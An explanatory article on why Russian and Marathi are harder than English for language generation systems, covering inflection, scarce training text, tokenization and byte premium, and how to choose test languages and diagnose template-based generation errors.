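# Testing language generation systems on morphologically complex and low-resource languages

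## Why Russian and Marathi are harder to generate than English

Natural language generation is the automatic writing of text for people to read. It includes machine translation, summarisation, image captioning and data-to-text generation, in which a program writes sentences from structured input such as a table or a list of fields and values. Typical products are weather bulletins, match reports and the replies of voice assistants. Kale and Roy (2020), in *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, observed that almost all research on neural methods for data-to-text generation dealt with English alone. In English, a writer can insert a name into nearly any sentence without altering the name.

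The running example is a restaurant assistant. Its input gives a restaurant's name (Pivo & Basilico), a meal the place is good for (dinner), whether children are allowed (yes) and a phone number. Each field is a slot, and its content is a slot value. A program can write the whole reply in one go, or it can use delexicalisation, which means first writing a sentence with placeholders, such as "X-name serves a good X-meal", and then filling in the values. In English the program can copy the values unchanged, but a Czech noun can have up to 14 forms, depending on its context. After the preposition *v* ("in" or "at"), for example, the restaurant's name has to become *Pivu & Basilicu*.

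Inflection is the changing of a word's form to mark its grammatical role, number, gender or tense. The lemma is the form listed in a dictionary. Case is the form a noun takes to show its role in the sentence, such as subject, object or location. English still marks case in some pronouns ("she saw him", "he saw her"). Agreement means that words such as adjectives and verbs must match a noun in gender, number or case, so swapping one noun for another can force changes elsewhere in the sentence. English has a little agreement too ("the book is", "the books are").

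Such errors rarely hide the meaning. A Russian who reads the equivalent of "in Moscow" with the wrong ending still understands it. But native speakers may find these mistakes "silly, jarring, or even offensive" (Chuklin, Zhao and Kale, 2022). Giving a person the wrong gender is an obvious example. Their paper, *CLSE*, introduced the Corpus of Linguistically Significant Entities, a collection of names in 34 languages with notes on the grammar of each.

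### One sentence in three languages

Chuklin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a template of a few words: "EMNLP will be held in", followed by a location (EMNLP is a yearly conference on language processing). For Paris or Peru the template works. For the Bahamas it lacks a "the", and a few names need a preposition other than "in". That is about the extent of the trouble in English, because the name itself never changes. The same sentence in Russian and Marathi looks like this:

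| Language | Lemma | "in X" | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Paris | in Paris | nothing |
| English | Bahamas | in the Bahamas | an article appears |
| Russian | Moskva (Москва, Moscow) | v Moskve | the ending |
| Russian | Vladimir (Владимир) | vo Vladimire | the ending and the shape of the preposition |
| Russian | Mal'ta (Мальта, Malta) | na Mal'te | the ending and the choice of preposition |
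| Russian | Sochi (Сочи) | v Sochi | nothing |
| Marathi | Mumbai (मुंबई) | Mumbait (मुंबईत) | a suffix appears |
| Marathi | Pune (पुणे) | Punyat (पुण्यात) | the stem changes and a suffix appears |

### Russian: six cases, two numbers

The full Russian sentence for Moscow is *Konferentsiya proydyot v Moskve*. The ending *-e* puts the city in the prepositional case, which Russian uses after certain prepositions, often for a location. The preposition alone does not determine the ending, since *v Moskvu* means "to Moscow".

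The Russian preposition *v* ("in") becomes *vo* before a word that begins with *v* or *f* plus another consonant, such as Vladimir, a city east of Moscow. A program can apply this rule from the spelling, but it can't tell from the spelling which preposition Malta takes. Russian speakers use *na* ("on") with many islands, including Malta and Cyprus, but *v* with Iceland, so somebody has to record the right preposition for each name or a model has to learn it from text. Sochi looks like an ordinary plural but keeps the same form in every case. *The Algorithmic Inflection of Russian and Generation of Grammatically Correct Text* (Sadykov and Zhukov, 2017) describes a program of about 35,000 lines that inflects Russian by rule and avoids dictionaries as far as possible, but still has to include a list of nouns that do not inflect.

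The word for "book", *kniga*, shows what a regular Russian noun does. It has six cases in the singular and six in the plural:

| Case | Main use | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | subject | kniga (книга) | knigi (книги) |
| Genitive | "of" | knigi (книги) | knig (книг) |
| Dative | "to", "for" | knige (книге) | knigam (книгам) |
| Accusative | direct object | knigu (книгу) | knigi (книги) |
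| Instrumental | "with", "by means of" | knigoy (книгой) | knigami (книгами) |
| Prepositional | after certain prepositions | knige (книге) | knigakh (книгах) |

Chuklin and colleagues print the same forms, but their caption mistakenly calls *knigu* in "I bought a book" dative. It is accusative, as their table shows. The twelve cells hold only nine different words, because *knigi* fills three of them and *knige* two. A reader who sees *knigi* alone can't tell whether it means "of the book" or "books". The endings also don't have separate parts for case and number. The *-u* of *knigu* marks accusative and singular at once, and linguists call languages that build words this way fusional.

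Sometimes the right form depends on what the name refers to. "I love Vladimir" is *Ya lyublyu Vladimir* if Vladimir is the city and *Ya lyublyu Vladimira* if he is a man, because the accusative of masculine nouns of this type has the same form as the nominative for things and the genitive for living beings. The slot value is spelled the same in both cases, so the program needs to know which slot it came from. Sadykov and Zhukov found a similar problem when they compared their program's output with OpenCorpora, an annotated collection of Russian text. The two matched for 98.6% of some 74,600 nouns, and about 27% of the nouns that caused mismatches can name either a living being or a thing, so their animacy can't be determined without context.

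Other words must then agree with the noun. "New book" is *novaya kniga* as a subject and *novuyu knigu* as an object. In the past tense the verb takes the gender of its subject, so "took place" is *proshla* for a conference (feminine), *proshyol* for a forum (masculine) and *proshlo* for a meeting (*soveshchanie*, neuter). If a template has a slot for the type of event, a fixed verb form will be wrong for most of the values. Sadykov and Zhukov count an average of about 11.7 different forms for a Russian adjective and about 44 for a verb, including participles and gerunds.

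### Marathi: a stem and a string of suffixes

Marathi is the official language of the Indian state of Maharashtra. Its verb normally comes last, and it uses postpositions, which function like English prepositions but come after the noun. "The conference will be held in Mumbai" is *Parishad Mumbait honar ahe*, literally "conference Mumbai-in going-to-happen is".

A Marathi noun has a direct form, which in the singular is the lemma, and an oblique form, the stem to which speakers attach nearly everything else. For example, *dar* ("door") has the oblique stem *dara-*, which gives *daras* ("to the door"), *darane* ("by the door") and *darashejari* ("beside the door"). Bapat, Gune and Bhattacharyya (2010) use this example in *A Paradigm-Based Finite State Morphological Analyzer for Marathi* to point out that the system is economical, since one stem serves for all the postpositions and a noun needs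 only four basic forms, the direct and the oblique in both singular and plural.

Before postpositions are added, a Marathi noun has fewer forms than the twelve of Russian *kniga* ("book"). The difficulty lies in deriving the stem from the lemma and in handling the many postpositions that can follow it. Marathi has three genders, masculine, feminine and neuter, and no firm rule predicts the gender of nouns that name things. The shape of the oblique stem depends on gender and the word's last sound: *ghoda* ("horse") becomes *ghodya-*, as in *ghodyavar* ("on the horse"), while *mulga* ("boy") becomes *mula-*. Bapat and colleagues needed 76 patterns to cover the 16,448 nouns in their lexicon, and they listed 142 postpositions.

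In *Finite-State Morphological Analysis for Marathi*, Ravishankar and Tyers describe three layers in an inflected Marathi noun. The innermost is the change from lemma to oblique stem, the next is suffixes close to the traditional cases, and the third is postpositions proper. Small particles can follow the postpositions, as in *gharamagehi* ("behind the house too"), which is made up of *ghar* (house), *-a* (oblique), *-mage* (behind) and *-hi* (too). The inner layer is fusional, like Russian, while the outer ones are largely agglutinative, meaning that they string together pieces that each have their own meaning. The process can also repeat. In *devasarakhyala* ("to the one like the god"), a suffix meaning "like" is added to *dev* ("god"), forming a new noun with its own oblique stem, which then takes the suffix meaning "to".

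A count of forms per noun therefore means little unless one knows where the counter drew the word boundary. An older lexicon that Ravishankar and Tyers reused for their analyser listed 968 forms for each noun pattern because its compilers included combinations with postpositions, whereas Ravishankar and Tyers judged that four forms were enough.

Place names follow the same system, though not uniformly. Bapat and colleagues state that in modern Marathi the stem of a proper name or a foreign word is the same as its lemma, so postpositions attach directly. This is true of *Mumbait*, which is the name Mumbai plus the locative suffix *-t*, but not of Pune. A headline in Lokmat's *Pune, Latest Marathi News* about a politician's expected visit has *Punyat*, translated as "in Pune" in the English version, where *-ya-* replaces the final *-e* of the name. *Bharat*, the name for India, also changes,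 adding *-a-* before the suffix to become *Bharatat*. The rule may describe recent borrowings, but it doesn't cover long-established names like these. A program that applied it to every city would produce the wrong form for Pune, one of the largest cities in Maharashtra.

The grammatically annotated Marathi text behind Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* contains the name *Bharat* ("India") in 15 suffixed forms, including "to India", "from India", "about India" and "via India". *Bharatat* and *Bharatamadhye* both mean "in India", so more than one form of the name can be correct in the same sentence.

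Specialists disagree on how to label these endings. Linguists traditionally count eight cases in Marathi, but some count only two, direct and oblique, and treat the rest as suffixes. Ravishankar and Tyers entered the *-t* of *Mumbait* as both a case ending and a postposition with the same meaning, and this duplication caused a few of their program's wrong analyses. The Universal Dependencies annotators labeled *Mumbait* accusative, as they did nearly every noun with a suffix. A tester who compares outputs by their automatic grammar labels could therefore mark a correct form as wrong or a wrong form as correct.

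Marathi verbs also agree with different words in different tenses. In the present tense, the verb agrees with its subject, much as in Russian. In *mulga puri khato*, "the boy eats puri" (a fried bread), the verb is masculine because the boy is. In the past tense, if the verb has an object, the subject takes the suffix *-ne* and the verb agrees with the object. "The boy ate puri" is *mulane puri khalli*, where *khalli* is feminine because *puri* is. If the boy ate a mango (*amba*, masculine), the verb would be *khalla*. If the object also takes a suffix, as it does when it refers to a particular person, the verb agrees with neither subject nor object and is neuter. Comrie's *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases*, in the World Atlas of Language Structures, gives the example "I saw the girl", where the verb is neuter although the girl is feminine. So the word that fills X in a template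 such as "the boy ate X" can change the verb's ending, but only in some tenses.

Russian and Marathi are written in Cyrillic and Devanagari, so a program must transliterate a name given in Latin letters, respelling it by sound, before adding a suffix. The Marathi version of the restaurant sentence in Kale and Roy's paper shows how this can go wrong. The first half of the restaurant's name, *Pivo*, is Czech for "beer", and the Marathi sentence has the word for beer in its place. *Basilico* is respelled by sound, with the postposition for "in" attached, and the phone number is in Devanagari digits. To write such a sentence, a program has to translate "dinner", transliterate the name and convert the number, but the input doesn't mark which value needs which treatment.

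Most vowels in Devanagari also have two written forms, a full letter used at the start of a word or after another vowel, and a sign attached to a preceding consonant. Ravishankar and Tyers had to add extra entries to their dictionary because the same ending begins with a different character depending on whether it follows a vowel or a consonant.

### Complex grammar and scarce text

Russian and Marathi are both harder to generate than English, but a system has far more text from which to learn Russian endings than Marathi ones. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many language models learn, Russian makes up around 6% of the pages and Marathi a few hundredths of one percent. This gap is much larger than the difference in the number of speakers. India's 2011 census counted about 83 million people with Marathi as their mother tongue, more than half of the roughly 150 million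 native speakers of Russian. Researchers still call Marathi a low-resource language, because the term describes the amount of digital text, datasets and tools, regardless of how many people speak the language.

Scarcity matters more where words have many forms, because each form of a name is rarer than the name itself. The annotated Marathi collection from Universal Dependencies has 5,259 different proper names in 6,834 forms, or about 1.3 forms per name. *Bharat*, one of the most frequent, appears in more than a dozen forms, but the typical name appears in only one, so a system that learned from this text would have to infer the others from similar words. The collection has only about 117,000 words and punctuation marks. A larger one would fill some of these gaps, but rare names would still appear in only one or two forms.

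The same shortage affects the tools for checking a system's output. Sadykov and Zhukov could test their Russian program on tens of thousands of nouns because OpenCorpora already existed. Ravishankar and Tyers complained that earlier Marathi analysers were not freely available, and they had to make their own reference list by hand. The list had 699 word forms, and their program's lexicon lacked the stems for 347 of them. Most of the analyses the program missed were of nouns and proper names, the words that fill slots.

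Chuklin and colleagues chose to test Russian for its inflection, Marathi for its lack of resources, and French as a widely studied language with plenty of data. Their corpus has 3,039 Russian names and 924 Marathi ones, and it records 31 grammatical attributes for Russian but only six for Marathi. The lower count probably reflects how much annotation the project had the resources to do, and it shouldn't be read as a sign that Marathi names have simpler grammar. Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu also have exactly six attributes. Together with Marathi, these are the eight languages that the paper describes as low-resource and for which the project could not guarantee annotators with a degree in linguistics. Eight languages from two unrelated families are unlikely to be equally complex, and Hindi, a close relative of Marathi, has 18 attributes.

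Comparing Russian with Marathi can't easily separate the effects of complex grammar from those of scarce data, because the languages differ in so many other ways. An experiment by Kale and Roy comes closer, because it keeps the grammar fixed and varies only the amount of data. They knew of no public data-to-text dataset in any truly low-resource language, so they simulated one with Czech. They trained a model to translate between English and Czech, then trained it further on about 3,600 examples of restaurant sentences. When the first stage used all 57 million pairs of translated sentences, 1.9% of the outputs left out or garbled at least one slot value. The rate was 1.4% with a tenth of the pairs and 12.5% with a hundredth (570,000 pairs).

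Czech grammar was equally complex in all three runs, so the loss came from the shortage of text. However, the measure detects missing facts but reveals little about wrong endings, and many languages have fewer than half a million translated sentences. Researchers disagree about how much complex grammar adds to the difficulty once a model has plenty of text. A bad score in Marathi therefore has at least two possible causes, complex grammar and a shortage of text, and a good score in Russian rules out neither for Marathi.

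## Choosing test languages: grammar, script and amount of data

A low score in Marathi can come from complex grammar, scarce text, or the way computers store Devanagari and split it into tokens. More text would help with scarcity and a better tokenizer with the splitting, but neither may be enough if grammar itself is the obstacle. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much of the difference in performance between languages grammar explains, and a tester who ignores this dispute can easily choose languages whose scores have no clear meaning.

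### Perplexity and the early studies

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict text one piece, or token, at a time. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units in a large sample of text, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often tens of thousands of tokens. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Because the merges depend on frequency and not grammar, a cut can fall in the middle of a stem or an ending.

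Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

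Cotterell and colleagues (2018) compared 21 languages, and Gerz and colleagues (2018) compared 50. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, report that both groups found models did worse on languages with richer morphology, but that the effect in the 21-language study largely vanished when the researchers replaced words with their lemmas. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, instead report that Cotterell's study and a follow-up by Mielke and colleagues (2019) found that only general statistics, such as text length in characters and vocabulary size, predicted difficulty, not grammatical features. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) describes a progression from Cotterell's study to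 Mielke's, with vocabulary size replacing inflection as the better predictor.

Vocabulary size depends partly on grammar, however. Russian *kniga* ("book") adds nine distinct word forms to a vocabulary, while English *book* adds two, so a count of distinct words already reflects much of the inflection. Park and colleagues (2021) later used Bible translations and a longer list of grammatical features. According to Hirak and colleagues, several features predicted difficulty for a model that used byte-pair tokens but not for one that used single characters. This suggested that the tokenizer was at least partly responsible for the difficulty.

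### Three explanations for the gap

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first tested whether language models perform worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish than on fusional ones such as English. They reanalysed Gerz's data, allowing for differences in the amount of training text, and the gap remained. It also appeared in benchmark scores from five multilingual models or model families, including BLOOM and LLaMA 2. But European languages tend to be fusional and to have plenty of text available, and none of these models was trained on equal amounts of text in each language.

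For a more even comparison, the researchers used 1,989 monolingual models covering 252 languages, which Chang and colleagues had trained in 2023. Each language had up to 12 models, in three sizes (4.6, 11.6 and 29.5 million parameters) and trained on four amounts of text, from one million to one billion tokens. Agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity. Morphological type explained some of the variation even after they accounted for language family, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.02).

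One possible cause is that tokenizers cut words in the wrong places. For example, a tokenizer might split *books* into *boo* and *ks*, which hides its parts, *book* and *-s*. To measure this, Arnett and Bergen built MorphScore, with word lists for 22 languages, half of them agglutinative and half fusional. Each word has one marked boundary, typically between its stem and a suffix. A tokenizer gets 1 for cutting there, even if it also cuts elsewhere, and 0 for missing it. MorphScore is the average over the words that the tokenizer splits. In Basque *aldiz*, the boundary comes before the *z*, so *aldi* + *z* gets 1 and *al* + *diz* gets 0.

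Poor word splitting does not appear to explain the gap. Agglutinative languages scored higher on splitting quality, averaging 66.3% against 53.3%, and the scores did not predict perplexity.

This result is weak evidence about Marathi. Neither Marathi nor Russian is among the 22 languages, and the word lists exclude words whose stem changes, so a form like *Punyat* ("in Pune") could not appear. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that a tokenizer can get a perfect score for *gathered* by splitting it into eight single letters, since one of the splits falls before *-ed*. MorphScore also ignores boundaries between suffixes, of which a Marathi noun can have several. In Russian words with at least three parts, Poelman and colleagues found that a tokenizer split the word at 44% of the boundaries between stem and suffix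 but only 15% of those between suffixes.

Tokenizers might instead serve agglutinative languages badly by needing more tokens for the same content or by using their vocabulary inefficiently. Arnett and Bergen counted tokens in parallel text (the same sentences translated into each language). Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average, but the count did not predict perplexity. They also computed Rényi entropy, which is higher when a tokenizer uses its vocabulary more evenly. It was higher for agglutinative languages and explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type. Arnett and Bergen treat high entropy as a defect, while Poelman and colleagues consider it an advantage because more of the vocabulary then gets enough training.

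### Byte premium

The remaining explanation is the amount of text. Equal numbers of bytes do not hold equal amounts of content, because UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Devanagari character. Vowel signs count as separate characters, so the written unit मुं, which opens the name Mumbai, takes nine bytes. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs for a given content divided by the number English needs. The sentence about a conference in Mumbai shows the calculation:

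| Language | Sentence | Characters | Bytes | Bytes relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The conference will be held in Mumbai | 37 | 37 | 1.00 |
| Russian | Конференция пройдёт в Мумбаи | 28 | 53 | 1.43 |
| Marathi | परिषद मुंबईत होणार आहे | 22 | 60 | 1.62 |

The Marathi sentence takes 60 bytes: 19 Devanagari characters at three bytes each and three spaces at one byte each. The ratio is well below 3 because the Marathi sentence has fewer characters than the English one. Marathi has no word for "the", and "in" is a single letter at the end of the name.

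If 1.62 were the average for all Marathi text, 10 megabytes of Marathi would hold as much content as 6.2 megabytes of English (10 ÷ 1.62), and matching 10 megabytes of English would take 16.2 megabytes of Marathi. The 1.62 comes from one sentence and only illustrates the method, since a real byte premium comes from a large body of matched text. Premiums go up to about 5 for some languages.

In 2024 Chang and colleagues trained a set of models called Goldfish on amounts of text scaled in this way. Arnett and Bergen repeated their comparison with these models on 154 languages. The average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Of the three explanations, correcting the amount of data reduced the gap most. Arnett and Bergen concluded that a language's type of morphology does not make it harder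 for a model to learn.

The printed t value of 1.180 and p value of 0.077 are inconsistent. A t of 1.180 would give a p of about 0.24. The printed p fits a t of 1.780, so one digit may be wrong. Neither p value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Objections and later evidence

An 8% gap in the same direction remains. Poelman and colleagues point out that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 13 attempts if agglutinative and fusional languages did not differ. The result is weak evidence for a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference has disappeared.

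It is also unclear what made the gap shrink. Poelman and colleagues found that only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. The models and training text also changed between tests, and the tokenizers' maximum vocabulary rose from 32,000 to 50,000 tokens. Isolating the effect of byte premium would require training pairs of models for each language that differ only in whether their text is scaled.

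They also doubt that perplexities from different languages can be compared at all. Their example is a Spanish question about whether someone can play chess, which could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". If the Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the two English ones have 22 and 18, Spanish looks easier or harder than English depending on which translation the researcher chose.

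Another objection to scaling the data by byte premium is that it may compensate for a difficulty partly caused by grammar. A language's byte premium depends partly on its script, which has nothing to do with grammar, but also on the length of its words, which depends on morphology.

Poelman and colleagues suggest that a language is hard to predict when many different tokens can follow each token within a word. In debates from the European Parliament, they counted an average of 2.1 different neighbours per token in English, 4.6 in Czech, 4.7 in Polish and 7.1 in Finnish. The collection does not include Russian, but the related languages Czech and Polish are both about midway between English and Finnish, even though linguists class them as fusional. Poelman and colleagues did not check whether the measure predicts how well models perform, which would be its main test.

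In their survey of the literature, Shani and colleagues largely agree with Arnett and Bergen. They attribute most differences between languages to design choices: how tokenizers split text, how much training data each language has, and how languages share one model's limited capacity. They think morphology does harm in combination with these choices. But the survey relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

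Hirak and colleagues studied much larger models and the text they produce. They had two translation systems, NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) and Tower+ (9 billion), translate from seven languages into 52. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words the output shares with a human translation. They estimated how far the target language's morphology predicted the score, controlling for the amount of web text, the script, the source language and how closely the two languages were related. They measured morphology by the type/token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

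Tower+ scored lower on languages with richer morphology (p < 0.001), but the effect was small. Its coefficient was −2.0, compared with 6.3 for the amount of web text, and adding morphology to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 67% to 69%. Whether the developers had trained Tower+ specifically for the language mattered far more. For NLLB-200, the effect of morphology was not significant (p = 0.16) once the analysis included word order. The average number of tokens per word made no significant difference in either system, which counts against the idea that tokenizers explain most of the gap in scores.

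In an older, even more tightly controlled experiment, Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) trained translation systems on artificial versions of English with case endings and free word order. Hirak and colleagues report that these versions were harder to learn than ordinary English when training text was scarce. Because the content and script stayed the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that grammar alone can make a language harder to learn, at least for small systems with little data. It also suggests that complex grammar and scarce text worsen each other's effects.

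None of this shows how often a system will write the wrong ending. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them are endings. For example, if one token in a 20-token sentence carries the case ending, a model that gives the correct ending a probability of 0.9 will nearly always write it, while a model that gives it 0.3 will often write something else. If the two models predict the other 19 tokens equally well, their perplexities differ by less than 6%, which is smaller than the gap that Arnett and Bergen found was no longer significant. The chrF++ score has a similar weakness, because a wrong ending often changes only one or two letters.

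The models in Arnett and Bergen's 252-language comparison were tiny by current standards, with under 30 million parameters. The contrast between agglutinative and fusional languages also groups Russian with English, so Russian could be harder than English even if there were no gap between the two types. Marathi doesn't fit either type well, since its stem changes are fusional and most of its suffixes are agglutinative.

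### Web text and token costs in current models

Neither side disputes that the amount of text matters. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured how closely performance follows the amount of text available. The benchmark covers 30 languages and 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. In its round-trip translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and other models judge how much of the meaning was preserved. The English sentences are the same for every language, so the scores can be compared across languages. A separate task tests grammar directly.

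A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. On a scale from 0 to 1, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Fijian scored 0.29 and Guarani 0.31. The correlation was equally strong within the Indo-European family, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between European languages and the rest.

A correlation of 0.86 means that web share accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores. Maltese is one exception, scoring around 0.74 with only 0.003% of the web. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which brings high-quality translations and steady investment. They did not include a measure of morphology in the analysis. The task also tests meaning, so it can miss a wrong ending that disappears when the text is translated back into English. A tester can use web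 share to estimate how much meaning a model will preserve in a language, but not how well it will inflect names.

They also measured how many tokens each language needs per character, relative to English. These are the results for three families of tokenizers:

| Language (script) | Google Gemini | OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Latin) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Thai (Thai) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
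| Korean (Hangul) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Chinese (Han) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Khmer (Khmer) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Dzongkha (Tibetan) | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| Tigrinya (Ge'ez) | 3.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

The same Khmer document takes about six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's, which matters because providers charge by the token and limit the length of a text in tokens. Comparisons down a column, between languages, are less reliable. A Chinese character carries more content than a Latin letter, so the true ratio for Chinese is well below 3.2 when the content is the same. Byte premium avoids this problem because it compares texts with the same content, but it ignores the tokenizer, which may merge many bytes into one token.

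The published figures do not include Devanagari or Cyrillic. A tester can get figures for both by running a few hundred parallel sentences in English, Russian and Marathi through each system's tokenizer and dividing the Russian and Marathi token counts by the English count. If one system needs far more tokens for Marathi than another and also makes more errors, its tokenizer may be part of the cause, though Hirak and colleagues' result is a reason to check other causes too.

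### Three ways to choose

Typological sampling means choosing languages that differ as much as possible in structure. The simplest way to measure diversity is to count language families and scripts. The 30 languages of Burkert and colleagues come from 14 families plus Basque, which has no known relatives, and use 13 scripts. A finer method averages the distances between all pairs of languages in the sample, using a database such as URIEL, which has separate figures for ancestry, geography, syntax and sounds. A high average can be misleading, because ten European languages plus ten from East Asia would be far apart on average but still leave out most of the world's variety.

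For testing inflection, variety in inflection matters more than general diversity among languages. Differences in sound systems, for example, have no bearing on written endings. Mean size of paradigm, the number of different word forms in a text divided by the number of lemmas, is more relevant. The annotated Marathi text's 1.3 forms per name is this measure applied to names. Such measures depend on the text as well as the language. Hirak and colleagues used eight measures of morphology that were available for only 33 of the languages in their translation test set.

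Another approach is to group languages by resources. Burkert and colleagues use three tiers of ten languages, based on web share, institutional support and the availability of digital tools such as spellcheckers. The tiers don't always follow web share. Korean and Arabic are in the top tier, although Czech and Indonesian have more web text, because the leading AI laboratories all train and evaluate their models specifically on Korean and Arabic. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but is in the lowest tier because much of the Philippine web is in English.

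Marathi's share of the web would probably put it in the middle tier, with Nepali (0.053%) and Tamil (0.049%). Chuklin and colleagues called it low-resource, which is reasonable compared with French or Russian, but a good score in Marathi doesn't imply a good score in Guarani, which has about 0.001%. Tiers also become outdated. Across the models in the benchmark, average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the lowest tier and only from 0.82 to 0.85 in the highest.

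Burkert and colleagues accepted only languages with a settled standard, a recognised authority on usage and one spelling system. They left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two scripts. These criteria make errors easier to define, since native speakers will mostly agree on what is correct, but they exclude some of the languages whose training text is probably the least consistent.

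The third option is a contrast set small enough for human raters to check every output, such as the French, Russian and Marathi used by Chuklin and colleagues. Those three languages are all Indo-European, so the set is not typologically diverse, and three languages are too few to estimate a trend. A contrast set allows direct comparisons, each of which should change as few things as possible. A larger sample is better for measuring how a system performs across the world's languages, and it can also change which system ranks first.

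### A two-by-two design

No language in the French, Russian and Marathi set combines little text with little inflection. A tester who finds many errors in Marathi therefore can't tell whether a shortage of text does more harm in a language with complex inflection than in one with little inflection.

A two-by-two design fills the gap. In the table below, "inflection" refers only to what happens to names, since names are what usually fill slots. Each cell has two languages, with their shares of Common Crawl:

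| | More text | Less text |
|---|---|---|
| **Names mostly keep their form** | French (4.6%), Indonesian (1.10%) | Khmer (0.009%), Tagalog (0.010%) |
| **Names change their form** | Russian (around 6%), Czech (1.15%) | Marathi (a few hundredths of 1%), Icelandic (0.038%) |

The second language in each cell uses the Latin script, so these four can serve as a separate design in which script hardly varies. Indonesian names do not inflect. Tagalog verbs have many forms, but the language marks a name's role with a small word in front of it. Icelandic has four cases and Czech seven, and both apply them to place names, so "to Reykjavík" in Icelandic is *til Reykjavíkur*. French is less simple than the table suggests, because the preposition depends on the place (*à Paris*, *en France*, *aux Bahamas*).

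Different pairs answer different questions:

| Comparison | What it mainly tests | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Czech and Indonesian | inflection, with plenty of text | language family |
| Icelandic and Tagalog | inflection, with little text | language family, and Icelandic has about four times the text |
| Czech and Icelandic | amount of text, where names inflect | the details of the case systems |
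| Indonesian and Tagalog | amount of text, where names do not inflect | verb morphology |
| Marathi and Icelandic | script and tokenization, with little text | Marathi's chains of suffixes |
| Marathi and Nepali | changes to the stem of a name | smaller differences in grammar |
| Russian and Marathi | none of these separately | script, text and type of inflection all change |

Nepali is a useful comparison for Marathi. Both are Indo-Aryan languages written in Devanagari, with roughly the same share of the web, but Nepali normally attaches "in" to a place name without changing the stem. If a system writes correct Nepali but fails on Marathi *Punyat* ("in Pune"), the script and a general shortage of text are unlikely explanations.

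Comparing the four Latin-script languages can also show whether scarce data and inflection make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 2% of names wrong in Indonesian, 5% in Tagalog, 4% in Czech and 15% in Icelandic. Having less text then raises the error rate by 3 percentage points where names keep their form and by 11 where they change. The 8-point difference is the interaction, the extra harm from having both problems at once. Czech has about 30 times as much web text as Icelandic, while Indonesian has about 110 times as much as Tagalog, so a larger increase in errors for Icelandic would be stronger evidence of an interaction than if the two ratios were equal.

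Web share is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, as Maltese shows, and one language may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the design. Using both languages in each cell gives some protection. If French and Indonesian behave alike but Russian and Czech differ from each other, the tester should look for something specific to Russian or Czech before attributing the difference to inflection. The inputs should also have the same content in every language, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect harder sentences in one language.

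## How generation systems produce inflected text, and where they fail

Generation systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose a Marathi sentence about an event in Pune attaches the suffix for "in" to the plain name instead of using the correct form, *Punyat*. One system may have pasted the name into a template, and another may have picked the wrong entry from a list of forms. With a large language model, the name may have been too rare in the training data for the model to learn its stem. Each fault needs a different fix, so a tester should know how a system builds its sentences before drawing strong conclusions from its errors.

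### Templates

In the simplest design, a developer writes sentences with gaps, such as "EMNLP will be held in X", and the program copies a value into the gap. This takes little work, and the program can't invent facts. Its errors in Russian are also easy to predict. It always writes *v Moskva* instead of *v Moskve*, and it makes the same mistake with every other name that has a separate prepositional form. The words around the gap also stay fixed, even verbs that should agree with the value.

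Developers can avoid some of these errors by putting an ordinary noun before the name. In Russian *v restorane "Pushkin"* ("in the restaurant Pushkin"), the word for restaurant takes the ending and the name keeps its dictionary form. Dušek and Jurčíček (2019), in *Neural Generation for Czech*, note that Czech speakers often use such constructions to leave foreign names uninflected, though the result is somewhat less fluent. A system that always writes this way will make few mistakes with endings, but its score doesn't show whether it can inflect a name.

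Another option is to fill the template and then pass the sentence to a second model that corrects its grammar. To train the corrector, a developer can take correct sentences, put the names back into their dictionary forms, and have the model restore the originals. This requires ordinary text but no list of inflected forms. Unless the corrector also receives the slot type, however, it has to guess whether the Vladimir in *Ya lyublyu Vladimir* is the city or a man. It can also change an unusual restaurant name into a common word, which replaces a grammar error with a factual one. A tester should therefore keep the text before and after correction, and count the endings the corrector repaired, the correct endings it damaged and the names it altered.

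### Lemmas, tags and a choice of forms

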